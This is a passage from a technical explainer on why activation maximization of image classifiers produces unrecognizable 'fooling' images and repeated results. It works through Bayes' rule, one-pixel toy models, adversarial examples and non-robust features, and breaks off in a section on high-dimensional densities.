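# Image classifiers as p(y|x), and why activation maximization needs a model of images

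## Image classifiers as probability models, and activation maximization

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a probability for each category on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks. Training sets millions of numbers inside the network, and it is hard to tell from those numbers what any single part of it responds to. Activation maximization is one way to find out. A researcher picks one unit of the network and searches for the image that makes it respond most strongly, hoping the image will show what the unit detects. In its plain form, the search tends to return pictures that nobody can recognize, and much the same picture each time. Both failures have to do with the fact that a classifier models which category an image belongs to, but not which images are likely to occur.

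### From pixels to class probabilities

A network takes an image as a list of numbers, written x. CaffeNet, a classifier that appears often in this literature, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x contains 154,587 numbers.

The network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the early layers apply the same small grid of weights at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. The last layer has one unit per class, which means 1,000 units for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most of the classifiers discussed below.

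The raw outputs of the last layer are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits of an image do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(y|x) = e^(z_y) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_y is the logit of class y, and the sum is over all classes. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a picture.

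| Class | Logit z | e^z | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
| ship | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 3.17 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities. The probability of "cat" can therefore rise even if the cat logit stays the same. If the other two logits fall to −1 and −2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.976.

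The last column of the table shows the cross-entropy loss. The course notes *Linear classification* write it as L = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j), where y is now the correct class, which equals −log p(y|x). With the logits above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture is of a cat and 3.17 if it is of a ship. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label, and it is largest for confident mistakes. Training averages the loss over the labelled images and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower that average.

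The loss has no term for p(x), the probability of the image itself. The classifier takes the image as given and predicts only its label. In *Deep Learning*, a Georgia Tech lecture, Xu gives p(y|x) as a typical output of supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and places p(x) under unsupervised learning.

### Four distributions and Bayes' rule

Imagine drawing one photograph at random from all the photographs in the world, together with its correct label. Four probabilities describe the draw.

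- p(x), the image prior, says how likely the image x is, before anyone asks about its label.
- p(y|x), the classifier probability, says how likely the label y is once the image is in hand. A trained network supplies an estimate of it.
- p(x,y), the joint model, says how likely this image and this label are to turn up together.
- p(x|y), the class-conditional distribution, says how likely the image is among the draws with label y only.

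(Pixel values are so finely graded that p(x) is strictly a density, like the height of a bell curve, and not the probability of one exact image. The algebra is the same.)

There are two ways to build up the joint probability. One can draw the image first and then the label, or the label first and then the image:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Dividing by p(y) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)

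Once the class is fixed, p(y) is a constant. If one photograph in ten shows a cat, the division multiplies the value of every image by ten and leaves their ranking alone. For a fixed class, then,

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Anyone who wants typical pictures of cats wants images with a high p(x|cat), and the formula asks for two ingredients. A classifier supplies one of them. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, took this line as the starting point for a method that adds the other.

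### Preferred stimuli, from the cat's brain to the network

Searching for the input that most excites a unit is an older idea than deep learning. Neuroscientists call this input a cell's preferred stimulus. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats while projecting light and dark spots into the animals' eyes. For about a month the cells hardly responded. Then, as Hubel recounted in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), one cell fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, rather than to the dot, and only when that line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

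By their longer 1962 study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel could often predict a cell's best stimulus from a map of the regions where light excited or inhibited it. For many cells the best stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. For other cells they could make no such map, so they continued to try many shapes. Trial and error can find only the stimuli that an experimenter thinks to project or projects by chance.

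With an artificial network the search can be systematic, because the whole network is open to calculation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned it into an optimization problem and gave it the name activation maximization. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the input is x (some authors write s(x)). The image to find is

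x* = argmax a(x)

that is, the x at which a(x) is largest. For a deep network no formula gives the answer, so the search goes uphill in small steps, a procedure known as gradient ascent:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

The search starts from an image of random pixels. The gradient ∂a(x)/∂x contains one number per pixel, which measures how much the activation would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these numbers in a single backward pass. Each pixel value then moves slightly in the direction that increases the activation, with the step size η controlling how far. This repeats until the activation stops growing or a fixed number of steps is reached. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

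Erhan and colleagues restricted the search by holding the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) at the dataset's average, rescaling the image after every step. Without a limit, the search would never end, because a first-layer unit responds in proportion to its input, so doubling the brightness of a good pattern doubles the activation. With the norm fixed, the best pattern for a first-layer unit is a copy of the unit's own weights, up to scale. The results are more interesting for units in higher layers. The networks had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from 12-pixel-wide patches of natural photographs, and the search found patterns like digits for some third-layer units, and gratings and corners for others.

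Erhan and colleagues also tried a second method. One of their two networks, a deep belief network, can generate images, so they could hold a single unit "on" and sample images from the network. These samples come from p(x|unit on), whereas activation maximization looks for an x that maximizes p(unit on|x). They used Bayes' rule to show that the two methods agree if p(x|unit on) is concentrated tightly enough around one image. In their experiments, the samples looked like training examples, while the maximized images looked more like parts of images. They thought the parts might show more accurately what the unit itself does, since a sample also reflects all the other units.

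### Why synthesize an image at all?

A simpler way to find a preferred stimulus is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this method but thought the results would be hard to interpret. It is unclear how many photographs to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each photograph matters, which is not easy to identify by inspection. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, which could be a unit for birds or a unit for branches. They add that the most informative image may not be in the collection, since any collection covers a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers commonly look at the nine photographs with the highest activation,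 but all nine may be of one kind even when the unit responds to several. Synthesis does not depend on a collection, and it works when the training data are not available, but the image it produces may not show anything real, as a photograph would.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to the class outputs of a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet categories, by their own account for the first time. They started from a blank image and subtracted a penalty on large pixel values from the objective. They maximized the class's logit rather than its probability. As the table of cats, dogs and ships shows, a search can raise the probability of "cat" by lowering the other classes' logits, without making the picture any more like a cat. They also tried maximizing the probability, which produced worse pictures. But according to the 2019 survey,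 an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala", a similar antelope, and may excite it even more strongly.

The technique, now often called feature visualization, is still used. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *SALVE* (2025) uses it on features that a second network extracts from the activations of the first. Researchers have also brought it back to neuroscience. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) links a network to brain scans and searches for images that activate chosen regions of the human visual cortex.

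### Two complaints, and a model with one pixel

The first complaint is that the images are unrecognizable. In the 2019 survey, a search that starts from random pixels and increases CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output with no other constraint ends in fine-grained noise. The network classifies this noise as a bell pepper, though people see nothing in it. Such pictures are called fooling images. Zhu and Cangelosi report the same kind of noise from unconstrained searches over pixels with newer networks.

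The other complaint is that the images repeat. Different random starting points tend to lead to nearly the same picture (called mode collapse below), even when a unit responds to several kinds of thing. One unit in CaffeNet, for example, responds to the faces of both people and lions. Erhan and colleagues saw this repetition in 2009, when most of their nine random starts per unit gave roughly the same pattern. They welcomed it because one dominant pattern was a convenient description of the unit. But one pattern is a poor description of a class such as "dog", because dogs and photographs of dogs vary so much.

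Nobody can draw p(x) for images with 154,587 numbers, which makes both complaints hard to examine directly. A model in which an "image" is a single number x is easier to handle. It has two classes, A and B, and both are equally common. Images of class A follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean +1 and variance 1. Images of class B follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The image prior is the average of the two curves:

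p(x) = ½ p(x|A) + ½ p(x|B)

Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Gaussian Bayes Classifiers*, call this route generative: one first describes what the data in each class look like and then obtains the classifier from Bayes' rule. Since the classes are equally common, their probabilities cancel:

p(A|x) = p(x|A) / (p(x|A) + p(x|B)) = 1 / (1 + p(x|B)/p(x|A))

The two bell curves have the same height and width, so their ratio depends only on the exponents. The exponent of p(x|B) is −(x+1)²/2, that of p(x|A) is −(x−1)²/2, and the difference between them is −2x. Therefore

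p(A|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

At x = 0, halfway between the two means, the classifier gives A and B a probability of one half each. At x = 1, the centre of class A, it gives A a probability of 0.881. A softmax over the logits x for class A and −x for class B produces the same function, so this is also a small neural classifier. Logistic regression can arrive at it without the bell curves, by learning p(y|x) directly from labelled examples. Sanghavi (2025) notes in *Generative Models for Classification* that logistic regression, like the bell-curve classifier, separates the classes by a linear rule, but learns the rule differently.

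## Why a high class probability does not make an image natural

The one-pixel classifier p(A|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) agrees with Bayes' rule at every x, so no better classifier exists for its two classes. A search that maximizes its output still runs far away from the images of class A. Much the same happens with real networks, and the explanation comes in four steps:

1. Training constrains p(y|x) only where there are training images, and a single p(y|x) fits infinitely many image priors p(x).
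2. A search that climbs p(y|x) with no other constraint may move to any image at all.
3. p(y|x) is highest where the evidence against the other classes is most extreme, which is usually not where images of class y are most common.
4. So the image at the end of the search need not resemble class y, or a photograph of anything.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave a version of this argument as its leading hypothesis for why networks assigned near-certain labels to pictures that people could not recognize. The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true, and each of those can be tested.

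### What training leaves open

The cross-entropy loss averages over the training images, so it contains no term for an image unlike any of them. Suppose the training set of the one-pixel world has 1.3 million examples, as many as ImageNet's. There is then about a five-in-six chance that none of them lies beyond x = 6. Logistic regression still gives a class probability at x = 10, where there are no examples nearby, because it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds and extends that line beyond the data.

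A classifier also needs this kind of extrapolation to be useful. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) describes the common view that a deep network's many layers let it give sensible probabilities in regions with no training example nearby. For example, a photograph of a familiar object from a new angle can be very far, pixel by pixel, from every photograph in the training set. But the loss rewards good extrapolation only indirectly and does not measure it.

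Better extrapolation would not give us p(x) either. If classes A and B have means m and −m and both have variance m, the two exponents differ by 2x for every m, so the classifier is always 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). In the original toy model, m = 1 and an image at x = 10 practically never occurs. With m = 10, x = 10 is the most typical image of class A. Someone who has only the classifier cannot tell whether m is 1 or 10. More generally, multiplying p(y|x) by any image prior gives a valid joint model.

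### The most certain image and the most typical one

CaffeNet takes 154,587 input values, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so the number of possible images has about 372,000 digits. Almost all of these images look like television static. The plain update rule of activation maximization does not keep the search within the small fraction that look like photographs. Only the starting image, the size and number of the steps, and the range of pixel values limit which images the search can reach.

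In the one-pixel world we can follow the search exactly. The gradient of log p(A|x) is 2/(1 + e^(2x)).

| x | Classifier probability of A | Density of class A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 4×10⁻⁹ |

Images of class A are most common at x = 1, but the gradient there is still 0.24, so the search continues past that point. The gradient is positive for every x, so the search never converges, although it slows down a great deal. With a step size of 1 and a start at x = 0, it reaches about x = 3 in a hundred steps and needs some 120 million to reach x = 10. Most researchers prefer to maximize the logit, and that search does not slow down. The logit of class A is x, so its slope is always 1 and the search reaches x = 10 in ten steps.

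The ratio of class A's density to class B's rises between x = 1 and x = 10, even though both densities fall. Class A's density falls from 0.40 to about 10⁻¹⁸, while class B's falls to about 2×10⁻²⁷. An image at x = 10 would therefore almost certainly belong to class A, and the classifier is right about that. But the classifier probability only compares the two classes at a given x and doesn't measure how rarely images occur there.

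The image with the highest class probability does not always lie at infinity. If class A is narrower than class B, with a variance of ¼ instead of 1, the classifier probability peaks at x = 5/3, where it is 0.966. The search stops there, 1.3 standard deviations from A's mean on the side away from B. A's density at that point is 41 percent of its maximum, so the result is only a slightly exaggerated A. The degree of exaggeration depends on the shapes of the classes and, for a trained network, on how it extrapolates.

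### Confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about this extrapolation for a large family of networks. The only nonlinear parts of these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero), leaky ReLUs, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small block. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

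Now take almost any image x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that has left one can never come back to it. There are only finitely many, so beyond some α the path stays in one region for good. There the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant of that region. Let k be the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. Its probability is

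p(k|αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} e^(α⟨v_l − v_k, x⟩ + a_l − a_k))

Every product ⟨v_l − v_k, x⟩ is negative, so every term of the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability tends to 1. The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in the region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The one-pixel classifier is the simplest case, with a single region and the two logits x and −x.

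Pixel values, however, are limited to a range, here 0 to 1. Multiplying an image by a very large factor takes it outside that range, so the theorem does not directly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and test smaller factors. They took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor that brought a network to 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then clipped every value above 1 back to 1. Across four datasets, 98.7 to 99.9 percent of the clipped images still got more than 95 percent confidence. A factor of 8.1 pushes about 88 percent of uniformly distributed values above 1, so many of these images must have been almost plain white, with scattered specks.

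Another of their tests is closer to activation maximization. They started from blurred noise and searched for changes of at most 0.3 to each pixel value that would raise the network's highest class probability. The table gives the average of that probability for networks with ordinary training.

| Training data | Test images | Noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
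| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

All four networks were more confident about the optimized noise than about real test images, even though the noise showed no structure from the training data. High confidence on such inputs is not guaranteed when the range is bounded, but it still occurred in these networks.

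Other classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data. They also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise optimized to mislead them. On CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence on optimized noise from 1.000 to 0.112 with no loss of accuracy on photographs, but scaling the input far enough still produced 99.9 percent confidence. For ordinary photograph classifiers, the main exception is adversarial training, which makes a network resist small deliberate changes to its input.

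### Fooling images

In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune hoped to evolve pictures that people would recognize, not pictures that would fool a classifier. For each class, their program kept the image that had received the highest probability so far. It picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the result through a network. If the new image got a higher probability for some class than the image stored for that class, it replaced the stored image.

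They encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel was a separate number that mutated independently. In the indirect encoding, a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The networks were LeNet, for handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet, for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
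|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct encoding mostly failed on ImageNet, but for 45 classes it produced static that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99 percent confidence. The indirect encoding's 88.11 percent confidence is about what the network gives natural photographs, even though people who did not know the labels would not have named the objects.

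The indirect encoding could produce recognizable pictures. People on a website called PicBreeder had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and had arrived at recognizable objects, which AlexNet often labelled sensibly too. Limits of the encoding therefore don't explain why evolution mostly found unrecognizable pictures when selection was based on class probability.

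Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little noise, until the confidence reached 99.99 percent. The results were again mostly unrecognizable. Starting from random pixels also produces unrecognizable images, such as the "bell pepper" noise in the 2019 survey.

The evolved pictures contained features of their target classes. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence usually fell a little. Each pair of fox ears adds a bit more evidence for "fox" over the other classes, just as x = 10 is more evidence for A than x = 1, even though a photograph rarely contains a dozen pairs. In the later survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe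 "bell pepper" images from milder searches that scatter several pieces of pepper across the picture. They ask whether the network learned the whole pepper or only the shiny green skin that distinguishes peppers from other things.

The lowest confidences were for cats and dogs, of which ImageNet has many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish. One is that the softmax makes classes compete, so a picture has to score high for "Japanese spaniel" and low for "Blenheim spaniel", and few patterns do both. The other is that the network had seen so many cats and dogs that it overfitted them less.

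Nguyen and colleagues tried to add the missing constraint through training. They created a class for "fooling images", filled it with their own evolved pictures, retrained the network and evolved new pictures to fool it. For digits they repeated this through 15 networks, and the last could be fooled with 99.99 percent confidence, like the first. For ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but the new network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the fooling class. It had learned to spot pictures made by formulas, which is little evidence that it could tell natural images from unnatural ones in general.

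They suggested that a model of p(x,y) might be harder to fool, since one could discount a confident label whenever p(x) is low. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet. Four years later, Hein and colleagues were less hopeful about this approach, which depends on an accurate p(x), and pointed to new evidence that generative models can also give high density to images of the wrong kind.

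### Adversarial examples

A year before the fooling images, Szegedy and colleagues had started from photographs. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a network assign a chosen label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]^m

where f is the network's decision and m is the number of pixel values. They could not solve this exactly for a deep network. Instead they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and looked for the weight that gave the smallest change that worked.

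For every network and every sample they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a change that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet labelled every image in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while the classifier still got 51 percent right under Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large, which left the digits hardly readable.

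These pictures break the link between class probability and appearance in a different way from the one-pixel model. At x = 10 the toy classifier is right but the image is rare, whereas the "ostriches" look like ordinary photographs of something else and the network is wrong. Unconstrained activation maximization can produce an image that is both unnatural and misclassified. In the Plug and Play paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe both fooling images and adversarial examples as products of a search that gives the image prior a weight of zero. A prior should easily reject static, but to reject a school bus with an invisible "ostrich" pattern, it would have to be sensitive to differences of one or two brightness levels.

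### Why the patterns are so fine

Szegedy and colleagues imagined adversarial examples as small pockets that random sampling would almost never hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler explanation, which needs no pockets and not even a deep network. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n pixel values. Change every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. If the average size of a weight is m, the sum grows by

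ε · m · n

If each pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises a weighted sum, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. The effect therefore grows with n, even though each change stays at ε. With CaffeNet's n = 154,587, an ε of 0.007 and an illustrative m of 0.01, the sum grows by 10.8. If the sum is a class's logit and the other logits don't change, the odds of that class rise by a factor of about 50,000. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical effect is ε · m · √n, or about 0.03.

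Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are linear enough for the same sum to work on them, since designers choose nearly linear units to make training easy. They altered MNIST test images in one step, using only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and a network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The effect is plainest in logistic regression, where a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent errors made 99 percent errors after the change. The optimal change is the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and people see no trace of a 3 or a 7 in it.

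In activation maximization, neighbouring pixels often get opposite changes, partly because of how convolutional networks shrink an image. Suppose a layer applies a window three pixels wide and moves it two pixels at a time (a stride of two). Every second pixel falls into two neighbouring windows, and the pixels between them fall into only one. Backpropagation adds up the gradients from each window, so the total tends to alternate between larger and smaller values from one pixel to the next. In two dimensions, a pixel can lie in one, two or four windows. Max pooling also makes the gradient more uneven. Only the largest value in each block affects the output, so its position gets the whole gradient and its neighbours get none. Gradient ascent adds these uneven gradients to the image hundreds of times.

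The data may contribute too. Zhu and Cangelosi note that photographs consist mainly of smooth, slowly varying patterns. The gradient, however, often has large fine-grained components. In directions of image space along which training images hardly vary, the loss barely constrains how strongly the network reacts, just as it barely constrains the reaction at points far from the training images. How much each cause contributes is not settled. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an overview of the technique, reports that trained units respond strongly to fine patterns but does not explain why.

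### Newer networks

LeNet and AlexNet are old, and current classifiers may not behave the same way. Zhu and Cangelosi reported noise for newer networks in 2025, but this is weak evidence because they presented it as established and did not measure it. Their own pictures come from a regularized search, which describes the image by its frequencies and randomly shifts, rotates or rescales it at every step. They also adapted activation maximization to make adversarial examples for a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) and a vision transformer, and they describe the method as effective on both.

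Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, still start from this weakness and study what kinds of adversarial example a search finds in ResNets. All this evidence supports the view that ordinary training has not removed the problem. The evidence is weaker for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. Adversarial examples show that a transformer's class probabilities can be misleading for images close to a photograph, but they don't measure how often a search from random pixels ends in noise that the model classifies with high confidence. Hein's theorem does not apply to transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise affine.

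### Is the noise not simply the truth about the network?

One can object that these images don't need correcting. The network does respond to them, so perhaps they show what it detects and people are merely disappointed. The article *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, about a group of units in the classifier InceptionV1, explains that the search starts from random noise, so every pixel that has changed did so because the change made the unit respond more strongly.

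Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence for the objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst small change δ to each image, meaning E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss.

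"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether non-robust features matter on real photographs by training a new network on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Each picture, say of a dog, gets a small adversarial change that makes an ordinary classifier label it as some other class, say "cat". The picture still looks like a dog to people, but it is labeled "cat" in the training set. The new network is then tested on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

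With the wrong labels chosen at random, the new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. A trace of visible "cat" may have leaked into the changes, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a small leak of this kind. In a second version, they therefore replaced each class with a fixed other class, so that all the dogs carried the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would then get the test photographs systematically wrong, but the new network still got 43.7 percent right. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with the true classes in ordinary photographs.

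Researchers disagree about what those patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are real features, because if they were, it should be possible to learn good representations of images from them alone.

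Crawford and colleagues accept that non-robust features exist but argue that they account for only some adversarial examples. They call the rest bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. An adversarial change that also shifts the average prediction of these four probably uses a feature of the data, while one that doesn't probably exploits an accident of one training run. They confirmed the difference by slightly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered images. Typical adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1 percent of the time, whereas 85.7 percent of those built not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct label. Weak attacks included a sizable share of bugs, and stronger ones relied mainly on features of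 the data, with no sharp line between the two.

Their experiments altered photographs, so the result may not carry over to images that start as noise. But the fooling images of 2014 show a similar mixture. A second network with the same design but different starting weights gave the same label to about 64 percent of the images evolved against one ImageNet network. AlexNet gave the same label to only 20.7 percent of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, which has a different design. With 1,000 classes, even that is far more than chance, so the networks respond to some of the same features in these images, though much of the rest is peculiar to a single network or design.

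The objection is right that we can learn something from the images. For a security engineer, they may show the most important thing, since someone who can make a network classify static as a face could get past a camera, as Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2014. But a person may not be able to interpret the images. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs from patterns that people could not see, so those patterns held information that another network could use. Someone who looks at the bell-pepper noise learns that CaffeNet's output can go very high on a picture without a pepper, but cannot see which parts of the noise also help the network recognize real peppers and which are accidents of its weights.

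Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on non-robust features, a prior that makes its visualizations look natural hides some of what the network uses. They conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and that fixing this has to start with how the network is trained.

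## Why different starting points end in the same image

Different random starts tend to end in nearly the same picture. This tendency, mode collapse, is named after the mode, or peak, of a probability density. The Plug and Play paper by Nguyen and colleagues describes such runs as converging to the same mode.

The term "mode collapse" is better known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator classifies images as generated or photographic. If a few kinds of image are enough to fool the discriminator, the generator may never learn to produce the others. That failure is in the generator's weights, so fixing it requires training the generator differently. Activation maximization doesn't train anything. The classifier may recognize every kind of dog while the search keeps producing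 the same one, so the fault can lie entirely in the search.

Different starting points can end in the same image for several reasons. The search maximizes the unit's activation instead of drawing a sample, and it adds no noise. The images that activate a unit most can be unusual examples of its class. A single unit may also respond to several kinds of thing, while each search produces an image of only one of them or a confused mixture of several. The one-pixel model helps separate these causes.

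### A class with two kinds of image

Leave class B as it was, centred on −1, and give class A two kinds of image. Nine in ten lie around +1 and one in ten around +5, each kind with variance 1. If N(x; m, 1) is the bell curve with mean m and variance 1, then

p(x|A) = 0.9 N(x; 1, 1) + 0.1 N(x; 5, 1)

The two classes are still equally common, so Bayes' rule gives the odds of A against B as

p(A|x) / p(B|x) = 0.9 e^(2x) + 0.1 e^(6x − 12)

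Both terms grow with x. An unregularized search therefore passes the common kind at +1, passes the rare kind at +5 and keeps going.

In practice most researchers constrain the search. The simplest constraint is L2 decay, which shrinks the image slightly towards zero at every step and amounts to a crude image prior. With a decay of 0.1 and a step size of 1, the update is

x ← 0.9x + ∂ log p(A|x)/∂x

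The search stops where the gradient equals the decay, 0.1x, which happens only at x = 1.36. The gradient is larger than the decay below that point and smaller above it. Even a search that starts at +5, in the middle of the rare kind, ends at 1.36. The odds of A at +5 are 6.6 million to one, so the gradient there is less than a millionth, while the decay removes a tenth of the image's value at each step. Every run therefore returns the same good image of the common kind and never shows the rare kind, even though the classifier also classifies the rare kind as A.

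Even with the true image prior, the search does not reproduce the mix of images in class A. It climbs p(x)p(A|x), which is proportional to p(x|A). This curve has peaks at 1.00 and 4.99, with a valley at about 3.75, and each run climbs to the peak on its side of the valley. If the starts are spread evenly between 0 and 6, 38 percent of the runs end at the rare kind. If they come from a standard normal distribution around 0, only about one in 11,000 does. Neither figure matches the true share, which is one in ten. All the runs on one side of the valley also end at the same point, so the variety within each kind disappears too.

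Langevin sampling follows the same gradient but adds random noise, scaled to the step size, after every step. The noise keeps the image from settling on a peak and occasionally carries it across the valley. In the long run, if the steps are small enough, the image spends nine tenths of its time around +1 and one tenth around +5.

| Procedure | Where it ends | Runs that show the rare kind |
|---|---|---|
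| Ascent on p(A\|x) | Beyond both kinds | None |
| Ascent on p(A\|x) with L2 decay of 0.1 | 1.36 | None |
| Ascent on p(x)p(A\|x) | 1.00 or 4.99 | 38%, with starts spread evenly from 0 to 6 |
| Sampling from p(x\|A) | Anywhere in class A, according to its density | 10% |

A sampler crosses easily here because the valley is only a third lower than the smaller peak. The valley between two kinds of photograph may be far deeper, and then a sampler can stay with one kind for a very long time.

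Nguyen and colleagues point out that without noise, only the choice of starting image can make the results differ. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also describes activation maximization as mode-seeking.

### What lies at the peak

With one pixel, the peak of each kind is a typical image of that kind. This stops being true when an image has many values. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest when every value is zero, which gives a blank grey picture whose norm, or length, is 0. But the square of each value averages 1, so a sample's squared length is close to 150,528 and its length is close to 388. Almost every sample has a length between 385 and 391 and looks like static.

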